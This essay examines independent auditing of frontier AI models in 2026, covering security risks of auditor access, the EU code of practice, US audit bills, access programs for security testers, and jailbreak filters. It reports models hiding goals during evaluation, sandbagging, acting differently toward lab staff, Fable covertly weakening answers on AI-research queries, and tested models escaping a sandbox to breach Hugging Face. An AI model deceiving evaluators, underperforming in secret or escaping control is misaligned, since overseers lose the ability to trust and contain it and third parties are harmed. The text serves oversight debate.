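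In January 2026 they recommended level 1 for advanced AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Some assessments had already reached level 1. Levels 3 and 4 weren't yet feasible, and the estimate that they might be feasible during 2027 depended on heavy investment starting soon.

### The case for keeping auditors out

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the company's filters or monitoring and can train away its refusals. The company cannot take the model back. After Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in February 2023, the full model, including the weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

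Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, use that case to illustrate accidental exposure, one of seven kinds of security risk they identify. Their report, for the British defense think tank RUSI, had Google's support and drew on workshops with developers, evaluators and security specialists. Some of the risks depend little on how much an auditor may see. A competitor can train a copycat model on a model's answers to many ordinary queries. A thief can use an evaluator's stolen password, or an account that nobody closed when the contract ended, and can take more if the evaluator had more access.

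Companies also worry that audits could expose trade secrets, such as how they prepare training data. Casper and colleagues reply that employees may be more likely than auditors to take know-how to a competitor, since AI companies constantly recruit from one another. Hurel and colleagues describe a case in which US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing trade secrets. But auditors would have access in addition to employees, so they add to the risk even if each auditor is more trustworthy than an employee.

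The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) supports outside assessments "in appropriate contexts", as a complement to internal work. The forum is an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The forum says assessors should get only the minimum information necessary, and companies should protect training data and weights. The minimum depends on the task. Someone who checks the company's reasoning may need only documents, while someone who repeats its tests needs a nearly identical model and the exact prompts. The forum accepts that assessors who use their own methods may benefit from a version of the model with limited safety training.

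Matching access to the purpose of an assessment makes sense. A biologist checking whether a test measures real laboratory skill doesn't need the model's weights. But under the practices the forum describes, the developer decides when to bring in assessors and how deep they go. An auditor looking for something the company overlooked can't always say beforehand which document or layer of the model will reveal it.

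Several safeguards would give auditors more access while reducing the risk of leaks. Casper and colleagues suggest an interface through which auditors run their own programs on the weights while the weights stay on the company's servers. Auditors could first write and debug the programs on a mock model. The interface would need careful design, because auditors could reconstruct parts of the model from some intermediate results. For unrestricted access, auditors could work in a secure room at the company, much as international inspectors visit nuclear facilities. Confidentiality agreements and professional penalties, which are routine for financial auditors, would discourage leaks.

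Brundage and colleagues add that a secure testing environment should prevent the company from watching the tests, so that it can't train its next model to pass them. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software for this kind of mutual protection, but only on small systems that no customer was using. Until somebody shows that it works on a leading model, a company has some reason to hesitate over full access, but much less reason to refuse higher rate limits, scores or a supervised visit.

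The forum also notes that repeating a company's tests in full takes a lot of time and computing power, and that few people combine skill in testing AI with expertise in, say, biological weapons. A million dollars is not much for a frontier AI company, so the shortage of people is probably the more serious limit. More documents won't make up for that shortage. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, said that an auditor with a million documents gets as little done as one with none (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, 2026). "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he said.

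### When a clean test proves little

Some researchers doubt that testing a model's behavior can support the most important safety claims. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) considers a model with a hidden goal that it conceals whenever it is evaluated. Its test results would be identical to those of a model without such a goal. In the earlier arithmetic, p would be zero during the test and nonzero afterward, so 30,000 clean trials would provide no evidence of how the model behaves in use.

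Despite their objection, they accept that behavioral tests are often adequate for measuring bias, and that such tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability, since one successful demonstration is enough. The tests can't establish that a model has no hidden goal or never deceives. This is more of a problem for frontier-safety organizations than for fairness researchers, although a company that recognized a bias audit could cheat on that too.

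There is some evidence that models respond differently depending on who seems to be asking. In August 2026 the nonprofit lab Transluce reported that it had given models the same tasks while changing the user's identity. Krywko writes that the differences were small on average, but that the models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they had recognized the user. Newer ones no longer do, which makes the effect harder to detect.

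Seth and Sankarapu want auditors to supplement behavioral tests with evidence from inside the model. They cite a study in which simple classifiers that read a model's activations caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. If deception is rare, most of the flags would still be false alarms. Among 10,000 responses with a single lie, the classifier would flag about a hundred honest ones. The drop to 0.67 that Goyal and colleagues found also suggests such a classifier may fail on a new kind of lie. Seth and Sankarapu say these methods aren't yet mature enough to close the gap alone.

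Chiodo's answer is to observe models without their detecting it, for example by sampling their everyday work. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that this "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen". If a model might help someone make a biological weapon, an auditor who waits for that behavior to appear in ordinary use may find it too late.

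## Laws and bills that require audits, 2024–2026

An AI company can refuse to show an auditor anything beyond its public product unless a law or contract requires it to do more. New York City's hiring law made employers responsible for audits. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most capable models to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that such rules belonged in federal law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost and ignored how people used them. The European Union's AI Act became law in the summer of 2024, but legislators left the details of outside testing to a code of practice.

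### The EU's code of practice

The AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", which regulators presume if training took more than 10^25 calculations. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code that explains how to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign have to prove in some other way that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused, saying that the code went beyond the law.

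While negotiators were still working on the draft, Soder and Oueslati (2025), in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, called outside testing before release arguably its most contentious measure. They wanted to make such testing the default, because a company that tests only its own models is judging its own work. EU law already requires outside checks on syringes and boilers. They also argued on commercial grounds that a carmaker can demand safety certificates from its suppliers, but a small European firm that builds on a large company's model has to accept the terms it is offered. An independent assessment would give the small firm evidence that it lacks the bargaining power to demand.

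Industry representatives resisted a mandate. The comparison with boiler inspection is weaker than it looks, because AI evaluators mostly lack the kind of agreed limits that boiler inspectors test against.

For each systemic risk, the final code requires a company that signs it to have qualified independent evaluators test the model in addition to its own staff, with two exceptions. The company can skip outside testing if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It can also skip outside testing if it searched early and found no qualified evaluators, for instance after a public call lasting 20 working days, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Soder and Oueslati had proposed a nearly identical four-week search. The exception for similar models is more worrying because the company makes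 the comparison, so if its benchmarks miss a new ability, it won't know that the model needs outside testing.

The code's wording on researchers comes closer to the 2024 safe harbor than anything in US law does. After release, a company must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to its most capable version on the market, to the version with the fewest safeguards, and to the model's written reasoning if it exists. The company may not retaliate against them, legally or technically, for testing the model or publishing what they find. In return, they must not disrupt the service, misuse people's data, endanger the public or make threats, and they must follow the company's disclosure procedure. The company can delay publication for at most 30 working days, about half the customary 90 days, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because publishing the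 findings would increase the risk.

But the promise covers only evaluators the company has picked under its own published criteria. To be covered, Reid Southen, whom Midjourney banned after he tested its image generator uninvited, would have had to apply before testing.

Fairness researchers got less from the code. Every signatory must assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) had complained that the third draft made assessing threats to fundamental rights, including discrimination, optional. In the final version, companies must at least consider whether their models create other systemic risks, using a list that includes risks to fundamental rights, but each company still decides whether a biased model poses a systemic risk.

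### The Commission's access to models

The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. Its power to fine developers of general-purpose models began in August 2026. The Act mentions access through programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools", and a company could dispute for years what that phrase covers.

In March 2026 the Commission published draft rules that would settle much of that argument. Under the draft, the Commission could get a model's weights, the systems the model runs on, and whatever access the company gives its own employees. It could also make the company switch off any logging that would reveal how the tests worked. Uuk (2026) supported both powers in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a frontier-safety nonprofit.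 He cited the evaluation group METR, which warned in 2025 that its tests of OpenAI's o3 could not reliably detect a model that was underperforming on purpose.

Uuk was less happy with the rules on experts. The Commission would consider a candidate's ties to the company over the previous 12 months, such as shared ownership or contracts, but not research grants, free computing or seats on advisory boards. The EU's medicines agency looks back three years. But a strict rule might leave nobody to do the work, since many people who know how to test these models learned by building them. As a compromise, Uuk proposed admitting people straight from AI companies until August 2028 and tightening the rules after that. Both before and after that date, evaluators would have to wait a year before taking a job in the industry, to keep them from writing favourable reports in the hope of being hired.

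The draft does not provide for publishing results. Uuk asked for redacted summaries and for a formal way for independent researchers to submit evidence while the Commission is investigating a company. Without a formal way to submit evidence, even someone who had found the flaw under investigation would have no right to be heard.

### California and New York

California tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which requires much less than SB 1047 did. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Sen. Scott Wiener's office, lists its main requirements. The largest AI companies must publish their safety protocols and report the most critical incidents, and they may not punish whistleblowers. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, explains that legislators risk entrenching bad rules if they act too early and leaving people exposed if they wait. SB 53 therefore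 lets companies design their own precautions but makes them disclose evidence that the state can check.

SB 53 doesn't require audits. An earlier version would have required annual audits from 2030, but the legislature passed the bill without them. A company must describe how it uses outside assessors, but it can comply by reporting that it hardly uses any. The whistleblower protections cover only employees who work on safety risks, so outside researchers aren't protected. The law concerns catastrophic risks and doesn't cover discrimination.

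Anthropic endorsed SB 53. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the EU code or a testing agreement with the federal government, which would have exempted them from separate state rules. Singer and colleagues call the law a critical first step and want California to strengthen the supply of people who can evaluate models.

New York's RAISE Act also lost its audit requirement before it became law. As introduced in 2025, it would have made large developers hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after negotiating changes to bring it close to California's law. Illinois has since adopted a similar framework.

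### Certification as a shield

Some legislators wanted to establish auditors before requiring anyone to hire them. Their model comes from Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes "independent verification organizations", private bodies that a government licenses to check AI systems. Ohio's *H. B. No. 628* would create a state license for these organizations. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner op-ed by a Fathom author, argues that the public relies almost entirely on what developers choose to disclose, and that serious oversight needs a science of measurement that barely exists.

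California's version, SB 813, began in 2025 as a voluntary program. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify models, and certification would have given the developer an affirmative defense against some civil claims. A defendant who proves an affirmative defense defeats the claim. *Who's liable for AI harms*, in the newsletter Material Tech, objected that this "effectively removes the primary incentive companies have" to make their systems safe before release.

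Suppose a flaw has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion in injuries, and fixing it costs $4 million. A company liable for the injuries faces an expected cost of $10 million a year, so the fix is worth making. If a certificate removes that liability, the company saves money by leaving the flaw alone. The fix then depends on whether the certifier, a private body whose customers prefer favorable findings, notices the flaw and insists.

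Fathom replies that the protection would be partial and that companies would have to earn it. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes a plan in which companies certified to a heightened standard of care, in an area such as children's safety, would receive protection from "certain levels" of liability. In the example, a shield against half the damages would leave an expected cost of $5 million, and the fix would still pay for itself. A higher standard might also prevent injuries that a lawsuit could only compensate. So the objection is very strong against a broad shield but much weaker against a narrow one, provided the certifier's standard is higher than what a court would demand.

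Fathom's scheme was voluntary, so it had to offer companies a reward for taking part. If the law requires an audit, legislators don't need to offer immunity in exchange for cooperation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a proposed federal framework, treats liability for severe harms, with "no blanket safe harbor", as the backstop for the other obligations. That phrase refers to protection for companies, not for the people testing them, whom the safe harbor in the 2024 letter would have covered. The Center for Democracy & Technology has a similar worry about outside assessment in general, and warned in September 2026 that a badly built system could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

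SB 813 stalled in 2025, and Newsom signed a revised version in September 2026. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, which wrote it, says the law creates a voluntary framework that takes effect on January 1. The state will set requirements for verifiers' expertise, methods and independence, and convene working groups to identify safety standards. The office doesn't list a defense against lawsuits among the law's provisions. A certified company could still show a jury its certificate as evidence that it took care, and the jury would decide how much weight to give it.

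Newsom also signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and transparency, according to CIO Dive. Before SB 813 passed, a California State Assembly committee analysis said an audit under the bill could either check that a system obeys state law or assess it against an "advanced safety standard". Developers do not have to hire a verifier, but one could examine a biased hiring tool as well as a dangerous model, because state law includes bans on discrimination.

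### The FRONTIER Act

In Congress, the debate over audits became linked to whether federal law should override state law. Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support overriding state law, according to the Institute for Law & AI. He found Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who wrote that news of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that their June 2026 draft would have blocked state AI laws for three years. DLA Piper thought the draft could displace all three state laws on frontier developers, as it wrote in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Groups representing industry, civil society and labor opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation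 bill* (2026).

In July the two introduced a replacement, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which had the most detailed audit rules of any US proposal. They depended on a developer's size:

- Anyone who trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations would publish a report with each new model, including the results of its risk assessments.
- A developer that had also spent at least $1 billion on AI and taken in more than $50 million over three years would publish a safety framework and hire a third party every year to audit whether it had followed it.
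- At $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue, it would also need a licensed verification organization to judge, at least every six months, whether the framework was good enough.

The last two check different things. For example, a company's framework might promise to ask each new model ten questions about viruses before release. The company would pass the compliance audit by asking all ten, but the verifier would have to judge whether ten questions could detect any danger.

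The verifier's standard was open to argument because a developer's precautions would be adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. A company that expected its model to cure diseases could therefore justify considerable danger. "Catastrophic" meant a single incident that killed or seriously injured more than 50 people or destroyed over $1 billion in property, through weapons, crimes committed by an unsupervised model, or a model's escape from control. The definition did not cover discrimination, such as a hiring tool unfairly rejecting women, no matter how many people it affected.

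Auditors would have access to the records, staff and systems they reasonably needed. The developer could require compliance auditors to work on its premises and forbid them to take notes. Its restrictions on verifiers would have to be "narrowly tailored", and a verifier would have to report any that seriously limited its work. The developer would publish a summary of each compliance audit and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. Verifiers' reports would go to a new under secretary at the Commerce Department, and PolicyRisk's *HR9925* notes that the bill exempted them from freedom-of-information requests. A verifier could lose its license if models it had approved turned out to be unacceptably dangerous, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This gives verifiers a reason to be strict, or at least to make many recommendations.

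*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, presented the bill as a uniform standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules. Public Knowledge, a consumer-rights group that had criticized the June draft, supported the new version, according to Capitol Releases. Another endorser still wanted state laws to remain in force until their federal replacements were ready, and asked for clearer auditing provisions. Those provisions were inconsistent, since one clause would have sent the regulator the redacted audit report and another an unredacted copy. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

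In September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) sent Senate leaders a letter whose signers also included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The signers asked for mandatory independent audits and government safety standards, and asked the senators not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones. Anthropic was meanwhile circulating its own draft bill. After the draft leaked in October, Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it already was.

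### Three proposals in December 2026

Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on November 19. Two stronger proposals followed in early December. Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced the MONITOR Act, and two House Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, joined a Republican, Celeste Maloy, in publishing a draft of the SAFE AI Act. Under all three, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations, and the government could block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

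| | FRONTIER, as revised | MONITOR | SAFE draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Control over release | Government can block dangerous models | Developer needs approval first | Commerce Secretary can block release |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |
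| Republican backing | None formally; talks with Obernolte continue | None | One sponsor, Maloy |

Trahan's revision gives the letter's signers what they wanted on state laws, but that change has so far kept Obernolte's name off the bill. The signers also wanted government standards. The SAFE draft contains binding federal safety standards, but Hashim and colleagues report that Trahan's revision contains none.

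The Institute for Security and Technology points out that there are only about five frontier developers, so a government testing team might be faster to set up than a new profession of private testers, and more independent. But if the team is short of staff, the result is either delayed releases or waived tests. In the framework the institute was reviewing, developers could go ahead with a release if the government missed its deadline.

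Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, had called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions and wanted a law requiring every company to accept them. The SAFE draft would embed evaluators in companies to test models before internal use and before sale. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which is nearly the opposite of a certification shield. Emergency powers to halt a model would start almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start after 18 months.

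These measures do little for people who test without an invitation. Hashim and colleagues describe no safe harbor for them in any of the three proposals. The July FRONTIER text would have let anyone confidentially report a "critical safety incident", but it required the under secretary to review only developers' reports and made reviewing the public's optional. The definition covered stolen weights, loss of control, catastrophic harm that had already happened, and models that deceived their developers in dangerous ways. It would not have covered a researcher's discovery of a new way to get weapons advice from a chatbot if nobody had been hurt.

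## Who may test for hazardous capabilities

Campaigners who agree that outsiders should test AI models still disagree about which outsiders should test for hazardous capabilities, because these tests can produce dangerous information. A fairness researcher who gets a hiring tool to reject invented female applicants harms nobody, but if a biosecurity researcher gets a chatbot to explain how to make a virus more dangerous, someone who stole her laptop could use the explanation too.

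### Three positions

Longpre and colleagues hold the most permissive position. The safe harbor they proposed in 2024 would protect "research activities that uncover any system flaws", including a model's tendency to help with weapons. Anyone who followed the rules could claim its legal protections.

Others would give more access to testers who have been more thoroughly vetted. Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors and giving them "deep, secure access to non-public information". They also support safe harbors for good-faith research, but only "targeted" ones, "conditional on auditor compliance with established best practices". The two views are partly compatible. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford is an author of both papers, although the second notes that its authors don't all endorse every claim.

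The third position is that only governments and a few organizations they trust should do this testing. US officials have acted in that direction without stating such a rule. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 they cut off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, and that OpenAI received a request to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Anthropic has since promised "designated government partners" expanded early access to its most capable models (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). But the company doesn't hold the third position, since it also invites strangers to report ways around its safeguards.

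### What secrecy costs

Company rules mostly restrain people who want to keep their accounts. Longpre and colleagues warn that "a mismatch can develop between malicious and non-malicious actors", because the rules discourage honest researchers from studying the weaknesses that attackers exploit. The mismatch grows when an attack takes many attempts. If a filter stops 99% of attempts to get past it, and the attempts are independent, someone who tries a hundred times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100). An honest tester may lose her account and stop long before the hundredth attempt, while a criminal can open another account under a false name.

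Access by invitation also favors people who know somebody at the company. Longpre and colleagues describe "a strong impression that access to OpenAI employees improves access" to the company's research programs. They offer this only as an impression, and accept that companies may have too few staff to handle all the applications. But a tester who hopes for another invitation has a reason to be tactful, and people from the same circles will probably try similar tests.

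There is some evidence that more testers find more flaws. Before Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, its staff, private organizations and the US and British governments spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Researchers at Amazon still found a way past the safeguards that this testing had missed, and the US government had learned of it within three days of the release. The finding was minor, and Amazon is a partner of Anthropic's rather than an outsider.

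### Whether the 2024 proposal answers its critics

Correct instructions for making a weapon are dangerous no matter who asked for them. An honest tester can lose a laptop, get hacked, or show the instructions to a colleague she has misjudged. Under the 2024 rules, she must delete any copies of other people's data that a flaw exposes, but she doesn't have to delete dangerous answers. A company could add a sentence requiring that too.

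Publication is a harder problem, because a way around a model's safeguards may still work on that model or a competitor's after the usual 90 days of confidentiality. Barton-Cooper and Gleave later proposed a better approach to this, in which researchers would publish only a general account and keep the full prompts and harmful answers secret.

A court can reasonably judge a researcher's conduct afterwards if the worst outcome is a leaked data set, but a lawsuit after an epidemic would come too late. The threat of one also wouldn't deter someone prepared to kill thousands of people. A company therefore gives up little by promising not to sue researchers, and it can still leave its filters on.

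Promising to keep accounts open is riskier, because suspensions do hinder some criminals. The proposal's best answer is to have universities or other trusted bodies approve researchers in advance, but that is still vetted access, with someone other than the company doing the vetting. For tests that would normally get an account suspended, the first two positions therefore differ mainly over who should do the vetting and how many people should pass.

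Vetting can go wrong too. In September 2026 Anthropic blocked several scientists whose biological research with its Claude models could have helped someone make a weapon, but it couldn't establish whether they had criminal aims, according to Life.ru's *Anthropic закрыла учёным доступ к Claude из-за риска создания биооружия* (2026), a Russian summary of a *New York Times* report. A university would have known more about the scientists and their laboratories, but it might have vouched for a colleague who didn't deserve it.

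### Who can use Anthropic's Mythos models

Anthropic has tried graded access on a large scale. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026), started in April, gave selected organizations a model called Claude Mythos Preview so that they could secure critical software. Anthropic later invited about 150 more organizations in over fifteen countries. On June 9 it released two versions of a single model. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners and put Fable 5, which has strong filters, on general sale.

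The filters are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers. The Decoder reports that they cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a filter flagged a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead.

Since October 2026, security professionals have been able to apply for fewer restrictions under the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). There are three tiers:

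| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it allows | Defensive work, such as analyzing malware and checking reported flaws | Authorized attacks on an organization's systems | Authorized attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
| Who may apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations only | Organizations only |
| Maximum users | No default limit; an individual's access covers only her | 75 | 25 |
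| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though reviews are running late | None; Anthropic reviews each application with the US government |

An independent researcher can get into the lowest tier with a passport, possibly a selfie, and a description of her work. At this tier, the program is more open than the 2024 plan for universities to vet testers, which offered little to anyone without an institution. But she can't apply for the higher tiers. A small testing firm can if it has been registered for at least a year, employs two certified testers, and meets some other conditions.

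The program also has the weakness campaigners complained about in 2024. Anthropic can reduce or end someone's access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, but the rules don't provide for an independent appeal.

The biology filters stay on in all three tiers, so biologists have to apply elsewhere. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, which describes the version released in November, directs them to the Life Sciences Verification Program.

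### What outsiders could test

These programs let people use Claude for their own work, such as looking for flaws in a bank's software. A hazardous-capability tester instead tests Claude itself to learn whether the model could give a criminal serious help and whether the filters would prevent it.

Outsiders can investigate the filters to some extent. Anyone with a suitable account can use Fable, and in July Anthropic started taking reports of possible cybersecurity jailbreaks through HackerOne. But a tester who gets nothing dangerous out of Fable can't tell whether the underlying model is harmless or is very dangerous behind a good filter. To find out, she needs a version with fewer safeguards, which requires Anthropic's approval. A security firm with Red Team Access can learn a good deal about the model's hacking ability in the course of its normal work. Someone who wants to know whether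 the model could help with a biological weapon has fewer options, and probably needs an invitation from Anthropic or a job at a government institute.

Anthropic also made one kind of testing unreliable without telling the testers. The documentation for Fable 5 disclosed that the model would recognize requests about developing advanced language models and "limit effectiveness" without notifying the user. Willison (2026) notes in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* that the company apologized and agreed to make the limits visible after AI researchers objected, though he would have preferred it to drop them altogether. The secrecy was worse for testers than the limits themselves, because a tester can record an open refusal but may mistake a deliberately weakened answer for a lack of ability and report it as such.

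### What the filters cost other people

Anthropic blocks some requests it considers probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls these requests a safety margin, and made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The company said at launch that the filters left more than 95% of sessions unaffected.

That average is of little use to a biologist, whose sessions are likely to be among those affected. In August 2026 Anthropic was still limiting researchers in biology and chemistry to its Opus models, and said that Fable would "continue to block professional biology and drug development queries". These researchers include many of the people best able to judge whether a model's answer about a virus is actually dangerous.

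Safeguards seem to reduce performance only slightly in some scientific work. On a benchmark of research tasks for AI agents, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. The two are the same underlying model, and Anthropic attributes the gap to Fable's safeguards. But a benchmark with few biology questions would show a small gap even if the safeguards blocked all of them.

### The June 2026 restriction

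On June 12, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, including those it employed. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The order gave no specific reason, but Anthropic traced it to the Amazon report. Amazon's researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but outside experts made much the same point.

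Two days after the order, 54 security professionals and vendors, led by former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, published an open letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. They asked the government to lift the restriction and "commit to an open, scientific and transparent process" for assessing AI risks (Poireault, 2026, *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models*). They accepted that the models were "quite good at finding flaws and weaponizing exploits" but said that others could do this too, and that taking the best tools away from defenders was dangerous. SC Media reported that the number of experts supporting the appeal had grown to more than 100.

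The signers wanted Claude back for their own work. Their argument resembles the one for a safe harbor, because in both cases the rules bind honest people more than criminals. But the demands Poireault reports don't include protection for people who test AI models. A security chief could sign the letter and still believe that only a few experts should test whether a model will help with weapons.

Nationality was also a poor way to decide whom to trust. Read literally, the order excluded staff of the UK AI Security Institute, who had helped test Fable's safeguards before its release, but not American criminals. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

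The government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 became available again the next day. The letter's effect is hard to judge because Anthropic had also spent those weeks working with officials on the safeguards. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, and it says the rare answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. The signers regained access, but the new filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding than before.

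The episode may make companies more nervous about outside testing. A modest finding by well-known researchers took a product off the market worldwide for almost three weeks. Companies and governments would be less likely to overreact if they agreed on how serious a given jailbreak was, and Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft asks four questions:

- How much further does the jailbreak take someone than existing tools would?
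- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much effort does it take to turn into a real attack?
- How easily could someone else find or obtain it?

Amazon's finding would score low on the first question. According to SecurityBrief UK, a jailbreak counts as severe only if it goes beyond what is already widely available or substantially reduces the skill, time or resources an attacker needs. This test is sensible for a single finding, but companies could use it as an excuse. If each company judges its own leaks against what other companies' models will do, the standard falls whenever one of them releases a model with weaker safeguards. Anthropic has asked academics and civil society for comments, and they could ask for a baseline that no AI company controls.

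### Models that anyone can download

A researcher who downloads a model's weights can remove its safeguards and test what it can do without anyone's permission, although the license may restrict her. Longpre and colleagues found that Meta's license for Llama 2 ended a user's rights if she used the model's outputs in litigation over intellectual property. Even then, Meta could not take back the copy on her computer.

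When an outside researcher finds a flaw in an open-weight model, the company can train a safer version, but the old one remains in circulation. A 90-day wait before publishing therefore gives the company no chance to protect people from the copies already downloaded. Testing such a model for hazardous capabilities is most useful before release, when the company can still decide to keep the weights private. Outsiders can test it at that stage only by arrangement with the company. This is one of the best arguments for vetted access before release, even though open models are the easiest to study afterwards.

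The case for secrecy about a closed model is weaker where downloadable models are equally capable. The government gained very little by keeping foreigners from using Fable 5 to write an exploit that Kimi K2.7 could also write. Where a closed model is well ahead, restricting access keeps some abilities away from criminals, but only until a comparable model can be downloaded. A company that limits testing for this reason should therefore review the limits regularly.

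### Proposals for wider access

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues want to expand outside access specifically for dangerous-capability evaluations. According to a summary by Goyal and colleagues, the scheme classifies how far an evaluator can see into the model, what she learns about its training data and safety, and how long she has. All three affect how far a reassuring result can be trusted. A biologist with full access to a model for two days may miss something she would have found in two months, and if nobody tells her which tests the company has already run, she may spend both days repeating them.

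This kind of expansion gives each evaluator more access but doesn't necessarily admit more evaluators. Brundage and colleagues would admit more through an accreditation program with several grades and endorsements for specialties. To protect the most sensitive material, they would let only part of an audit team see it, at the company's offices, or have an AI system summarize it for the auditors. An independent accrediting body would remove much of the favoritism that Longpre and colleagues describe, because researchers wouldn't need friends at OpenAI to qualify.

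Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a few evaluators inside companies with a lot of access and many outsiders who are more independent but see less. For testing hazardous capabilities, it makes sense to use both in different roles. The inside evaluators could study the model without its filters, while anyone who followed the safe-harbor rules could try to get past the filters on the public version and report what they found. These outside testers would see some dangerous answers, but only ones that a criminal with the same account could also get.

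Anthropic's programs already resemble this arrangement, but they have no clear place for outsiders who want to study the unfiltered model. In June 2026, Anthropic named "safety testers" among its priorities for expanding Project Glasswing. When the three tiers opened in October, it moved the project's existing members into Specialized Access, but no tier was for people whose job is to test Claude itself.

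## The campaign for mandatory audits after July 2026

The campaign for mandatory audits gained urgency in the summer of 2026 because of an accident at OpenAI. The company was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it never planned to release. It had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it ran the models in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. The models escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts openly available AI models. OpenAI (2026) disclosed this on July 21 and called it "an unprecedented cyber incident".

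The break-in lasted from July 11 to July 13, according to OpenAI's later technical report, but OpenAI didn't notice suspicious activity until July 19. By then Hugging Face had announced that it had been attacked. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* points out that Hugging Face had also contacted the FBI before OpenAI realized its own models were responsible.

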